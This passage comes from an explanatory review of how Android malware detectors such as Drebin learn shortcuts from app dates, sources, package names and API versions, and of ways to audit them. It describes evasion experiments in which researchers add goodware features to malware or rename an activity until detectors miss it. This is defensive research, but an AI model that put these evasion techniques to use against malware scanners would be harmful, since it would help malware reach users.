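Within a split, the detectors usually scored much closer together, with an average standard deviation of 0.046. Each detector beat the others on some measure in at least one split. The amount of training data does not explain the differences between periods, since the largest training set (34,620 apps from 2014 and 2015) led to the lowest recall.

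These F1 scores come from test sets that are half malware. When Tegegn and Rubin reduced the share of malware to a more realistic 10%, F1 fell by a further 0.197 on average.

Some studies still report much higher scores. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context*, which reimplemented 18 studies from 2013 to 2023 and tested them on 124,000 apps, found accuracies above 98%. Its dataset has classes of equal size, but their dates and sources may still differ. Even if they match, the scores could depend heavily on the choice of years, as the table shows.

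The detectors also tended to make the same mistakes. Tegegn and Rubin measured this on the split with the lowest recall, which tests on apps from 2016 and 2017. For each pair of detectors, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of apps that both misclassified divided by the number that at least one misclassified. It was 72.9% for Drebin and RevealDroid and substantial for every other pair.

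Some overlap in errors would occur by chance. On this split, the average detector missed 47 of every 100 malware apps and wrongly flagged 8 of every 100 goodware apps. If two such detectors made independent errors on 100 apps of each class, about 88 apps would be misclassified by at least one detector and about 23 by both, a similarity of 26%. The actual similarity between Drebin and RevealDroid is almost three times as high.

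Tegegn and Rubin conclude that the difficulty lies in the dataset and that combining the detectors would not help much. But detectors can make the same mistakes without relying on a shortcut. Recall on this split fell from 74.9% for 2016 malware to 31.1% for 2017 malware, so roughly three quarters of the missed malware came from 2017. If that year's malware was unlike anything from 2014 and 2015, all six detectors could have missed it whatever features they used.

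### How a steady source cue can hide drift

Almost all the detectors scored higher when the malware came from VirusShare. They caught 85.0% of it on average, compared with 73.9% of the malware from Google Play, while their accuracy on goodware was about the same (92.4% and 91.1%). The two datasets compare as follows:

| | Both classes from Google Play | Malware from VirusShare, goodware from AndroZoo |
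|---|---|---|
| Average size of goodware | 17.3 MB | 17.5 MB |
| Average size of malware | 14.3 MB | 7.3 MB |
| Average precision using only app size | 51.6% | 72.3% |
| Malware caught, first test year | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| Malware caught, second test year | 67.4% | 83.8% |
| Change | −12.9 points | −2.2 points |

Average precision summarises how well a measurement, here APK size, separates the classes across all possible thresholds. When the classes are equally large, a random ordering of the apps gives about 50%. Size was therefore almost useless on average for the Google Play apps, but quite informative for the VirusShare dataset.

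Size was also a more consistent cue with the VirusShare malware, which was smaller than the goodware in every split. The Google Play malware was larger than the goodware in the first three splits and smaller in the rest, so a size rule learned in the early years would later have favoured the wrong class.

The last rows of the table show the effect of drift. On Google Play, detectors caught far less malware in the second test year than in the first, as expected if malware changes. With VirusShare malware, recall hardly fell. Tegegn and Rubin suggest that cues from the difference in source outweighed the effect of changes in the apps. If malware from a repository remains recognisable by its origin, a detector can keep catching it even when its behaviour is new.

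A source cue could hide much of a detector's decline in recognising malicious behaviour. In a simple model, a detector catches a malware app if it recognises either the app's behaviour, with probability b, or its source, with probability s, and the two are independent. It then misses a share (1 − b)(1 − s) of the malware. If b falls from 80.3% to 67.4%, as recall did on Google Play, recall without a source cue falls by 12.9 points. With s = 80%, the same fall in b lowers recall by only 2.6 points, from 96.1% to 93.5%.

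This model does not fit the VirusShare results, however. To match the first-year recall of 86.0%, s would have to be about 29%, and recall would then fall by 9 points in the second year, but it fell by only 2.2. Detectors trained on VirusShare malware may have relied on its source instead of also learning about behaviour, since an easy cue leaves fewer training errors for the other features to correct. Alternatively, VirusShare's malware may have changed more slowly than Google Play's. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because using VirusShare changes both the malware itself and the match between the two sources.

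The contrast between the datasets does not depend on a few unusual years. The Google Play average covers ten splits and the VirusShare average covers eight, but the fall on Google Play is even larger, at 14.5 points, over the same eight periods. Without the worst period, the falls shrink to 10.3 points for Google Play and 1.5 for VirusShare.

### What a package name can identify

In practice, package names often indicate what code a package contains, although Tegegn and Rubin call them non-semantic on the grounds that a name has no relation to the code inside. *AndroLibZoo* (2023) lists 34,813 package names that represent only libraries. If one of these libraries secretly collects users' messages, its name is useful evidence that any app containing it is malicious, much like an antivirus signature.

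Names can also reveal a repackaging campaign, in which attackers insert the same malicious code into many legitimate apps. Keeping one version of each app does not remove these copies if the attackers publish each one under a new name. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2022) lists nearly identical apps among five factors that can distort published scores.

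Malware on Google Play comes in related groups. *Rotten Apples Spoil the Bunch* (Cao, Ahmed and Rubin, 2022) identified 1,238 malicious apps from the store and sorted them into 134 families, averaging about nine apps each. If the members of a family share packages, SIM could recognise new members by code that is actually malicious.

But the SVM could equally use package names unrelated to harm. A package might come from a tool for building simple apps that both honest and malicious developers use, or from an advertising library popular in one country. The SVM can also treat the absence of a common library as a sign of malware. *An Investigation into the Use of Common Libraries in Android Apps* (2015) collected 1,113 common libraries and 240 advertising libraries from about 1.5 million apps, and found that using them as a whitelist can improve malware detection. This suggests that library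 code can mislead a detector as well as help it.

SIM's score does not show how much each kind of name contributed to it. To investigate this, researchers could check which of the names with the largest weights belong to known libraries and examine what the code in those packages does. Renaming every package in the test apps would not settle the question, because a classifier that recognised a malicious library by its name would then fail just as badly as one that relied on an accidental cue.

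Song, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Signals to Behaviors* that whether an app is malicious depends on context as well as on what the app does. For example, silently uploading a user's files is normal for a backup app that advertises this function, but it is spying in an app that does not. Their detector, PRAXIS, uses a language model and program analysis to look for complete chains of code that carry out a suspected behaviour, and then assesses whether the user would expect that behaviour.

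Song and colleagues tested PRAXIS on goodware that requests many permissions, and it wrongly flagged 13.0% of these apps. The detectors they compared it with, including Drebin and MalScan, flagged between 54% and 80%. These apps were chosen to be difficult, so the rates do not apply to ordinary goodware, but they suggest that detectors often treat the ability to do something sensitive as a sign of malice, even when an app has a good reason for it.

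### Recognising goodware instead of malware

A detector can also score well by learning what harmless apps usually contain and flagging apps that lack it. In *On Benign Features in Malware Detection*, Cao, Badihi and colleagues (2020) found signs of this in Drebin. They trained it on 13,126 apps from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 9,426 from 2018 and 2019, with equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps from each year. Drebin achieved 99% precision, 94% recall and an F1 of 0.96.

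Of the 200 most common features in the training data, 59 occurred mainly in goodware. They included calls for notifications, for debugging logs and for managing accounts so that users don't have to log in again. The researchers attribute this to malware authors having little reason to make an app pleasant to use or easy to maintain. One account call occurred in 50% of goodware and 2% of malware, and Drebin gave it the twelfth-largest weight in favour of goodware. Adding only that call to the 4,404 malware apps Drebin had caught made Drebin miss 127 of them.

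Adding more goodware features had a much larger effect. Cao and colleagues added the most common goodware features to malware one by one, while holding false alarms at 1%. After 24 additions, Drebin caught only half of the malware. In a cruder attack, they merged each malware app with a randomly chosen goodware app, which lowered recall from 94% to 67%. The malicious code remained in both cases, so the changed verdicts depended on harmless features.

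They then reduced the influence of these features with a method called BClean. If a feature occurs in more goodware than malware, BClean divides its value by the difference between the two counts. The account call, for example, occurred in about 3,150 more goodware than malware apps, so its value fell from 1 to about 0.0003. An SVM would need a very large weight to make such a small value matter, and training penalises large weights. With BClean, F1 on the original test data stayed at 0.96, and recall after merging rose from 67% to 88%. Drebin could evidently score well without relying so heavily on signs of goodware.

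In this experiment, the two classes came from the same years but from different sources. The goodware came from Google Play and averaged 9 to 13 MB, depending on the year, while the malware came from VirusTotal and averaged 3 to 5 MB. Larger apps tend to contain more features of every kind, so malware may lack some features because of its source or size rather than its developers' intentions. The Google Play dataset of Tegegn and Rubin would be a better test, because its malware is nearly as large as its goodware.

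### A score of 0.80 from one missing call

Daoudi and colleagues examined which features Drebin needs when both classes come from the same year. They used separate datasets for 2017, 2018 and 2019, with random splits and apps from all of AndroZoo's sources. On the 2019 dataset, Drebin's F1 was 0.979 with about 1.2 million features and 0.908 with only 19.

Four of those 19 features were activity names. In the similarly reduced sets for 2017 and 2018, about 60% were component names or network addresses. Like Minnei and colleagues, the researchers attribute this to attackers reusing code without changing the names in it. When Daoudi and colleagues renamed a single activity in a malware app that Drebin had detected, Drebin classified the app as goodware. The cue is fragile, but the name was still a legitimate clue if the activity came from reused malicious code.

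The most informative single feature for 2019, getSystemService(), is harder to link to malicious behaviour. Apps use this very common call to access Android services such as notifications or location. Drebin reached an F1 of 0.795 with this feature alone by flagging apps in which it did not find the call.

The reason may be that many of the malware authors had used a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts an app's code until it runs. Static analysis cannot see the calls in packed code. In each dataset, the largest malware family was one that antivirus engines call Jiagu, which is also the name of a packer from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. The family's share of the malware rose along with the share in which the call was missing:

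| Year | Malware in the Jiagu family | Malware without the call | Goodware without the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 28.3% | 24.9% | 3.1% |
| 2018 | 50.2% | 61.4% | 2.0% |
| 2019 | 78.6% | 82.7% | 2.3% |

Daoudi and colleagues attribute the high score for 2019 to the dominance of this family, but do not link the missing call to packing. That link is an inference from the figures. Molina-Coronado and colleagues describe an earlier Windows study which found that detectors based on static analysis tended to respond to signs of packing. Honest developers also pack their apps to prevent copying, so a detector that relied on this cue would probably flag their apps too. The packer is also Chinese, and Daoudi and colleagues did not match the two classes by store, so part of this apparent sign of malware may reflect where the apps came from.

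## Is an old API version ever real evidence of malice?

An old target version can be evidence of malice, because Android exempts apps that have one from some of its newer restrictions, and malware authors have deliberately exploited this. A deprecated call such as getDeviceId() differs in that it does not exempt an app from anything. Both can also simply reflect an app's age or the store it came from.

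### How an old target version helps an attacker

Up to API level 22, Android granted all the permissions in an app's manifest at installation, according to *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026). Android 6.0 (level 23) introduced runtime permissions, so an app now has to ask for sensitive permissions while it is running, and the user can refuse each one. But Android still grants all of an app's permissions at installation if the app targets level 22 or lower, even on a newer phone, so that older apps keep working. *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps* (2021) notes that users of newer phones can revoke these permissions afterwards.

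Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Android OS Forward Compatibility Support for Legacy Apps*, found 2,376 places where Android 13's code treats apps differently depending on the API level they target. In 34.5% of them, Android is less strict with apps that target older levels. For example, apps that target level 28 or higher need the REQUEST_DELETE_PACKAGES permission to ask to uninstall another app, but apps with a lower target do not.

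The security company Symantec reported in 2016 that malware authors were still using the old permission model because they could more easily get every permission at once. Google later made this harder. Since Android 10, users have seen a warning when they first open an app that targets API level 22 or lower, according to Google. Android 14 blocks the installation of apps that target a level below 23. Google's *Behavior changes* explains that malware often targets older levels "in order to bypass security and privacy protections", and that some malware uses level 22 specifically to avoid runtime permissions.

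Android 15 raised the minimum to level 24, and Android 16 and 17 left it there, according to Bayton's *Android minimum target SDK matrix*. Malware that targets level 22 therefore can't normally be installed on a recent phone, although the block does not affect apps that were on the phone before it was upgraded. An attacker can still choose level 24 and avoid restrictions that Android applies only to higher targets.

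### Does malware target older versions than other apps?

Google's explanation shows that some malware uses the tactic, but the strength of an old target as evidence of malice also depends on how common old targets are in goodware. Android Authority's *Warnings will appear for Android apps not targeting Oreo or higher* (February 2019) reports that, according to Google, over 95% of the malicious apps caught by Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, targeted older versions. "Older" presumably means API level 22 or below, since the stated purpose was to avoid runtime permissions. The article gives no comparable figure for goodware.

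Old API targets used to be common in ordinary apps too. *Intra-Library Collusion* (2017) found that about 60% of apps with more than a million downloads targeted API level 22 or lower. Of the apps without runtime permissions, about 64% had been updated since Android 6.0 came out, which means many active developers had not switched to the new permission model.

This changed on Google Play when Google began requiring newer targets. From November 2018, every update had to target at least Android 8.0 (level 26). Cunningham (2019), of Google's Android security team, reported that over 150,000 apps added support for runtime permissions during 2018. By 2019, Android 8.0 was the most common target among the apps examined in *Scalable Online Vetting of Android Apps for Measuring Declared SDK Versions* (2019), although many still targeted Android 4.4 or 6.0.

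Old targets remained normal in stores without such a rule. Li and colleagues collected 130,461 apps from four of these stores in October 2023 and found that 62.5% targeted level 26 or lower. Only 0.7% targeted level 33 or higher, which Google Play required at the time. Many of the apps were old, but even among the 9% updated since Android 13 (level 33) came out, fewer than 8% targeted that level.

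For malware, the most detailed figures concern stalkerware, which lets someone secretly monitor another person's phone. *Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) covers 8,421 samples collected up to December 2022. Of the 6,855 with a known target version, 22% targeted level 22 or lower and 54% targeted level 26 or lower. Counting every sample with an unknown target as level 26 or lower would raise that 54% only to 62%, about the same as in the four stores. Stalkerware may not be typical of malware, though. The person who installs it usually has the victim's phone in hand and can grant the permissions, so its developers have less need to target an old version.

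Jadhav and colleagues suggest that stalkerware developers may deliberately target old API levels, because half of the samples first reached VirusTotal "after 2022" but most targeted level 28 or lower. But the collection ended in December 2022, so either "after 2022" includes 2022 or the samples existed before anyone uploaded them. If they existed earlier, the upload dates are weak evidence of how old a target was when the developer chose it.

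None of these studies compares the target API versions of malware and goodware from the same year and store, so it is unclear whether old targets are more common in malware, or by how much.

### Deprecated features when the years match

Liu and colleagues do compare malware and goodware from the same years, but they look at deprecated features rather than target versions, which Drebin does not use. The table shows the share of apps with at least one removed or deprecated feature among the ten or twenty that contributed most to Drebin's verdict:

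| Both classes from | Top ten: malware | Top ten: goodware | Top twenty: malware | Top twenty: goodware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 83% | 37% | 86% | 58% |
| 2018–2020 | 90% | 37% | 90% | 41% |
| 2010–2012 | 35% | 16% | 58% | 39% |

For 2018–2020, the difference between the classes in the top ten is 53 percentage points, though Liu and colleagues call it slight. It is almost as large as the 59 points they found with old malware and new goodware. The 2018–2020 data has equal numbers of malware and goodware from each year, so a mismatch in the recorded years cannot explain the 53-point difference.

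In 2010–2012, features that are now deprecated were already more than twice as likely to be in the top ten for malware as for goodware, assuming that Liu and colleagues used the same list of features for every period. Google did not deprecate GET_TASKS, HttpPost or getDeviceId() until 2014 or later, so developers who used them in 2010–2012 could not have been ignoring advice to stop.

A likely explanation is that Google deprecates some features, such as getRecentTasks(), because apps can misuse them. A list of deprecated features therefore includes some that have always been more useful to malware. These features may be linked with malware because of what they do rather than their age.

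However, the shares do not measure how many apps contain deprecated features. A feature can be common in goodware but rarely rank in the top ten because other features contribute more to the verdict.

### Deliberate choice, reused code or data collection?

The difference was much larger in 2018–2020 than in 2010–2012, so sensitive features may not fully explain it. Some attackers may have deliberately kept an old target version, along with old code that worked with it.

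Some malware writers may have reused malicious code without updating it. Guo, Fu and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Installation- and Run-Time Compatibility Issues in Android Benign Apps and Malware* that after an app is repackaged, its declared version may not match its code. A recent app can therefore contain a much older malicious component. In that case, deprecated calls are a useful sign of the component until someone rewrites it.

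The difference could also come from how the apps were collected. Liu and colleagues did not match the malware and goodware by app store. Most of AndroZoo's goodware has appeared on Google Play but most of its malware has not, so Google Play's rule on target versions would have pushed mainly goodware developers to update their code. Deprecated features may therefore partly indicate that an app came from outside Google Play. Liu and colleagues also do not say which type of date they used, so some malware recorded as new may have been old malware still in circulation.

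These explanations lead to different predictions:

- If the stores are responsible, the difference should shrink when both classes come from the same store.
- If attackers reuse code, the deprecated calls should be concentrated in components that many malware samples share.
- If attackers deliberately choose old targets, their apps should often combine a low target version with calls that Google added much later.

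The last pattern would need a comparison with goodware, because honest developers who put off changing their target version produce the same combination.

### The case against relying on old versions

One objection is that attackers can change the cue. Symantec's report described two malware families that had already begun to adapt to runtime permissions. Bankosy, which steals from bank customers, checked whether it still had permission to make calls before trying to forward the victim's calls. Cepsohord, which generates fake clicks on advertisements, went further and asked the user to restore any permission it had lost.

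However, an attacker who raises the target version to level 23 or higher to evade a detector loses the advantage of the old version, because the malware must then persuade the user to accept its permission requests. By contrast, removing a leftover request for GET_TASKS has almost no downside for the attacker, since Android no longer enforces that permission.

Another objection is that a rule based on old API targets can flag many harmless apps. Suppose malware makes up 100 of 1,000 apps, and 95% of it targets API level 22 or lower. If 60% of goodware also does, as among popular apps in 2017, a rule that flags all these apps catches 95 malware apps but raises 540 false alarms, so only 15% of the apps it flags are malware. If only 5% of goodware did, the rule would raise 45 false alarms, and 68% of the flagged apps would be malware. Even if attackers behave the same way, the strength of an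 old target as evidence therefore depends on how many honest developers also use one.

A dataset whose malware and goodware come from different years cannot show which of these situations applies. Malware from 2011 could not target the API versions common in goodware from 2019, so the target version would separate the classes almost perfectly even if no attacker deliberately chose an old version.

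Whether an old API version is an appropriate cue also depends on what it is used for, as Arp and colleagues point out about correlations in general. According to Google, Play Protect warns users about apps that target an API level more than two versions below the current one. The warning says that the app lacks the latest privacy protections, which can be true of a harmless app. One user reported seeing it when installing F-Droid, a store for open-source apps. The old target version is a valid reason for that warning, but it would not be enough to label F-Droid malware.

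### A test for a legitimate cue

A version-related feature is a legitimate cue for a malware detector if it meets two conditions:

1. It separates malware from goodware within a single year and store.
2. It is likely to keep doing so after the detector is deployed.

To check the first condition, one can divide the share of malware that has the feature by the share of goodware that has it, separately for each year and store. For example, if 40% of malware and 10% of goodware have it, the ratio is 4. If 10% of apps are malware, the feature then raises an app's probability of being malware from 10% to 31%. If the ratio is close to 1 in every year and store but high when all apps are pooled, the feature mainly indicates when or where an app was collected.

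Data from later years can help with the second condition, but it can't show how attackers will respond. For example, package names stayed informative for up to two years in Tegegn and Rubin's tests, but attackers can easily change them. What an attacker would lose by dropping the feature therefore also matters, as does whether a change to Android will soon make it useless.

The `getDeviceId()` call may meet the first condition for older apps, since its contributions to Drebin's scores suggested a link with behaviour as well as age. This evidence is not conclusive, because those apps did not all come from one store.

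The getDeviceId() call is less likely to meet the second condition. It no longer works for ordinary apps that target newer Android versions, so a detector that depends on it could miss recent malware. The call is part of Android's TelephonyManager. Kamol and colleagues studied detectors that use a graph of an app's calls, and found that TelephonyManager became less important as the time gap between the training and test apps grew. This result covers TelephonyManager as a whole, so it does not show how much getDeviceId() contributed to the decline.

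An old target version is unlikely to meet the first condition for new apps on Google Play, because malware and goodware there have to meet the same minimum. It might in other stores, but old targets are also common among ordinary apps there. In a dataset that mixes Google Play with other stores, the target version could indicate which store an app came from rather than whether it is malicious.

A fixed cut-off at level 22 also fails the second condition on phones with Android 14 or later, which normally block the installation of apps that target that level or lower. The gap between an app's target and the newest API level at the time of its release may be a better measure, because it does not go out of date with each new version of Android. The gap would still have to be larger in malware than in goodware from the same store.

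The target version could be stronger evidence when combined with permissions. An app that targets API level 22 and requests access to text messages gets that access at installation, while an app that requests no sensitive permissions gains nothing from the old permission model. A linear SVM with separate features for the target version and the permission can only add their weights, so it would need another feature for the combination. That feature would be closer to the attacker's tactic, but benign apps that have not been updated can have it too, so the feature would need to pass the same test.

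## How can one find out whether a detector relies on a shortcut?

An audit needs to check both whether the data contain a shortcut and whether the trained detector uses it. A detector may ignore a difference in dates between malicious and benign samples, but one that exploits the difference can score well on any test data that shares it.

### Comparing the two classes

An auditor can start by working out what share of the malware and of the goodware comes from each year. If the classes are equally large, the best rule based only on the year assigns each year to the class with the larger share. With m_y and g_y as the shares of malware and goodware from year y, the accuracy of this rule is:

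accuracy = ½ Σ max(m_y, g_y), over all years y

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of malware and goodware apps, and 90% of the malware and 10% of the goodware date from 2015, with the rest from 2018. A rule that labels every app from 2015 as malware would be 90% accurate. If the same share of each class dated from 2015, the rule would be 50% accurate. The same calculation works for app stores and target versions.

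Checking each property separately can miss a difference between malware and goodware that appears only when properties are combined. Suppose half of the goodware is new and from Google Play, and the other half is old and from another store. Half of the malware is old and from Google Play, and the other half is new and from the other store. Both classes have the same mix of years and the same mix of stores, but a rule that uses year and store together is 100% accurate. An auditor should therefore also train a small classifier, such as a decision tree, on the metadata alone and test it on held-out apps.

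An accuracy well above 50% means that a shortcut may be available, but it can also occur because a property like the target version is related to harm. A score near 50% is reassuring only if it holds in each period. In Tegegn and Rubin's Google Play data, app size barely separated the classes overall, but its average precision ranged from 44.1% to 62.0% in the individual splits.

A simple rule can also expose a dataset that is too easy. Arp and colleagues tested Kitsune, a network attack detector that feeds 115 features per packet into a group of neural networks. On recorded traffic from a simulated infection, it detected 88.2% of malicious packets at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows detected 99.6%, because the attack produced so much traffic. Such a result shows that a high score on the data proves little, but it does not show that the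 complex detector uses the same cue. The same is true of the result from Tegegn and Rubin's package-name classifier.

### Can the detector's features reveal the collection?

A detector can use an app's download date or list of stores only if the app's contents reveal them, because it does not receive them as inputs. To check whether the contents do reveal them, an auditor can train a second classifier to predict an app's period or source from the same features the detector uses.

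This classifier has to be trained on samples from a single class, for example to distinguish 2011 goodware from 2019 goodware, or VirusShare malware from Google Play malware. High accuracy then shows that the features reveal the period or the source. Training it to distinguish the malware collection from the goodware collection would not show this, because that is the same task as detecting malware.

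The auditor can then run the age classifier on the original test data and label as malware every app it classifies as old. If the detector is 98% accurate and this rule is 94% accurate, recognising age is enough to achieve most of the detector's accuracy, even though the age classifier was trained without any malware.

An app can also look old because of what it does. For example, old goodware often read the phone's identifier, and so does some malware of any age. Testing the age classifier on malware and goodware from the same year helps to separate the effect of behaviour from that of age. If it still classifies the malware as older, part of what it has learned is related to behaviour, or the recorded dates are wrong.

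### Datasets without dates

These checks need dates, which many datasets lack. In *Detecting Temporal Inconsistency in Biased Datasets for Android Malware Detection*, Hu, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that does not need them. They argue that earlier methods require knowing a dataset's year and struggle when the gap between the classes is small. Three of them had also worked on the swap test of Liu and colleagues.

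Hu and colleagues use machine learning on a selected set of features to detect temporal inconsistency in datasets. They assembled 78,000 malware and goodware apps from 2010 to 2022 to develop and test the method. They report that it detects the inconsistency in unknown datasets with 98.3% accuracy, whatever the size of the time gap.

The paper's abstract doesn't describe the features or the steps of the procedure. It also doesn't specify whether the 98.3% refers to single apps or whole datasets, or how accuracy varies with the time gap. A ten-year gap should be much easier to detect than a one-year gap.

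To check whether the malicious and benign apps in a dataset differ in age, one could train a model on apps of known date to estimate the year of any app, then compare the average estimates for the two classes. The individual estimates need not be precise. If they are typically off by two years in either direction, the average over 1,000 apps has a standard error of 2 / √1,000, or about 0.06 years, so a gap of a few months between the classes would be visible.

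However, errors that affect only one class would not average out. Malware authors often reuse old code, so the model might date their apps too early and indicate a gap between the dates of malicious and benign apps when there is none. Even a correct result doesn't show what a detector has learned from the dataset.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts

An auditor may not know in advance which cues to look for. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for classifiers of encrypted network traffic, which use technical fields such as addresses and timing values but not the content. Earlier research had found that some of these classifiers recognised mobile apps by the timestamps in their packets. Wang, Xie and colleagues built a tool, BiasSeeker, that examines the data for such cues without training a classifier. They tested it on 19 public datasets, some of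 which contain malware traffic.

BiasSeeker ranks each field X by how much it reveals about the label Y. The basic measure is mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))], over all values x and labels y

It is zero if the field and the label are independent. A field with a different value for almost every sample can appear informative by chance, so the researchers correct for this:

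AMI(X, Y) = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

E[I] is the mutual information expected from randomly shuffled labels, and H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a value is. The adjusted score (AMI) is about 0 when a field shares no more information with the labels than expected by chance.

Shortcuts and good signs of malice both score highly, so a person has to review the top-scoring fields and judge whether they have a meaningful connection to the task. For fields that may merely identify a device or session, Wang and colleagues replace absolute values with relative ones and measure how far the score falls. They also mask suspicious fields and check how a trained classifier's performance changes.

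Comparing absolute and relative values could also work for Android. An auditor could replace an app's target Android version with the gap between that version and the newest Android version when the app was released. If the association with malware disappears, the target version was probably a proxy for the date.

Ranking features individually finds strong cues but can miss many weak ones that together predict the label well. Wang and colleagues reason that a shortcut must have some statistical association with the label and should therefore appear near the top of the ranking, but a feature with a weak association can rank low. The call from the earlier example, which occurs in 70% of newer apps and no older ones, has an AMI of about 0.49 if all the malware is old and all the goodware is new. A feature that occurs in 60% of one class and 40% of the other has an AMI of only 0.03, but a vote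 of 101 such features was about 98% accurate.

*UNMASK* (2026) finds candidate shortcuts for text classifiers by having a language model read small batches of unlabelled examples and propose surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. Each proposal includes an expression that a program can evaluate as true or false for any example, so the later tests do not need the language model to judge whether an example fits the pattern. An expression for apps might be "contains the Mobile Ads activity and requests FOREGROUND_SERVICE". Such expressions could capture combinations of features that a ranking of single features misses, but the method would first need testing on app data.

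### Matching attribution to Android's history

An auditor can calculate how much each feature contributed to a trained detector's verdicts and look up when Google added or deprecated the most important features. A shortcut is likely if recently added features often support the newer class and rarely matter for the older one.

Dated features can be important to a detector even when its goodware and malware come from the same years. When both classes dated from 2010 to 2012, Liu and colleagues found an added feature among Drebin's ten most important for 67% of goodware and 48% of malware. An auditor should therefore use a detector trained on matched years as a baseline for the suspect one. A deprecated feature can also rank highly because it gives access to sensitive data, as getDeviceId() does.

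Attribution can also miss a shortcut when the shortcut's weight is spread over correlated features. Suppose a library adds 20 strings that always occur together, and the detector gives them a total weight of −1. Training an SVM penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 if one string has all the weight but only 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 if it is divided equally, so each string gets a weight of −0.05. A permission with a weight of 0.3 then ranks above all 20 strings, although the library affects the score more than three times as much. To avoid this, the auditor can add up the contributions of features that belong to the same library or period before ranking them.

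A detector may also flag an old app because it lacks a recent call, but Drebin's feature contributions don't show this, because an absent feature contributes zero. To capture the effect of absence, the auditor can measure each feature's contribution relative to the average training app, as w × (x − x̄), where w is the feature's weight, x is 1 if the app has the feature and 0 if not, and x̄ is the share of training apps that have it. If a call has a weight of −1 and 35% of the training apps contain it, its absence contributes −1 × (0 − 0.35) = 0.35 towards malware.

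For detectors more complex than a linear SVM, the explanation is usually an approximation, and different methods can give conflicting results. Fan and colleagues, for example, found that LIME and SHAP disagreed about READ_SMS. They also measured stability, or how consistent a method's explanations are for identical or similar apps. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, report that the other three methods in those tests, LEMNA, LORE and Anchor, had stability scores below 0.5. When Li and Gadyatskaya earlier tested methods that explain a whole detector, several of the methods scored zero. They also describe a user study in which practitioners often dealt with conflicting explanations arbitrarily, for example by relying on their favourite method.

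A safer approach is to repeat several methods, keep the features that recur, and then change those features in real apps to see whether the detector's score changes as predicted.

Li and Gadyatskaya distinguish explanations that match what a human expert would say from those that are faithful to the model. Faithfulness matters more for finding shortcuts, because an explanation that lists the SEND_SMS permission may satisfy an analyst even if the detector mainly used the app's age.

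Someone must also decide which features count as malicious behaviour. Li and Gadyatskaya know of only one study in which an expert evaluated explanations of malware detection, and it involved a single expert. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about getDeviceId(), for example. They should write down their criteria before they see the attributions, because it is easy to invent a malicious purpose for any feature that ranks highly. Arp and colleagues similarly advise defining a system's objective in advance.

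An example from Arp and colleagues shows how uncertain this step can be. VulDeePecker is a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. Its most important inputs included brackets, commas and number placeholders such as INT1. The researchers had noticed that some buffer sizes (the amounts of memory reserved for data) occurred almost only in code without flaws. They concluded that VulDeePecker relied on combinations of such artifacts.

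But the placeholders hid the sizes from the network, and the three most one-sided sizes occurred only 242 times in a dataset of 39,757 code snippets, so the attributions alone are weak evidence for this conclusion. A comparison with a simpler model is stronger evidence. At the same false positive rate of 2.9%, a linear SVM that used only runs of three tokens found 96.3% of the flaws, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker. Evidently, a model could score well on these data without following longer sequences of code.

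### Removing dated features and retraining

An auditor can remove the features suspected of being shortcuts from the test apps alone, which shows how much the existing detector depends on them. Removing them from the training apps as well and retraining the detector shows whether other features can replace them.

Arp and colleagues tested whether two methods for identifying who wrote a piece of code relied on a shortcut. They used 1,632 files by 204 participants in a programming contest. Many participants had pasted a personal template into every solution, including code that the solution never used. Removing the unused code from the test files reduced accuracy by 48% for both methods. After retraining on files without it, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original level. The classifiers had relied heavily on the templates, but could learn to recognise authors almost as well from the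 remaining code.

For malware detectors, the results could mean the following:

| Removed from test apps only | Removed everywhere, then retrained | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| small drop | small drop | the detector hardly used the features, or others carried the same information |
| large drop | small drop | the detector used the features, but others can replace them |
| large drop | large drop | the features carried information that the others lack |

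None of these results proves or rules out a shortcut. Features that replace the deleted ones may describe behaviour, or they may reveal age in a less obvious way. A large drop in performance after retraining may mean the auditor deleted real evidence of malice. So the auditor also needs to test the retrained detector on apps from other years. If it still flags old goodware, deleting the features did not remove the shortcut.

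Removing any useful features can lower accuracy, so the auditor should compare the drop from removing suspected shortcut features with the drop from removing the same number of equally common features at random. Setting features to zero can also create unrealistic apps, such as a 2020 app that uses no call introduced in the previous eight years. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried random masking and relative values.

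### Scores within single years

A detector cannot use the year to separate malware from goodware if both come from the same year. Its score on samples from a single year therefore measures how well it performs without this shortcut, provided the dates are correct.

The AUC makes the comparison simple, because it is an average over pairs of one malware app and one goodware app. For a dataset that covers several years:

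AUC = Σ m_i g_j AUC_ij, over all pairs of years i and j

AUC_ij is the AUC computed on malware from year i and goodware from year j. In the example with 90% of the malware and 10% of the goodware from 2015, only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the pairs consist of apps from the same year. If the AUC is 0.80 for these pairs and 0.99 for the rest, the overall AUC is 0.18 × 0.80 + 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.96, even though the detector performs much worse when the apps are from the same year.

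The auditor should also keep the detection threshold fixed and compare error rates from year to year. If the training malware was old and the training goodware was new, a detector that uses age will flag too much old goodware and miss too much new malware.

A detector can score low within a single year for reasons other than a shortcut. Some years are harder, as the wide variation in Tegegn and Rubin's matched data suggests, and a year with few apps gives an unreliable score. A detector trained on matched years provides a comparison. Scores can also be too high if old malware entered the dataset under a recent date, because the classes then still differ in age within the same recorded year.

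### Exchanging years or sources

If a detector was trained on old malware and new goodware, a swap test runs it on new malware and old goodware. The auditor leaves the detector and its threshold unchanged and measures the share of malware the detector flags, r, and the share of goodware it flags, f.

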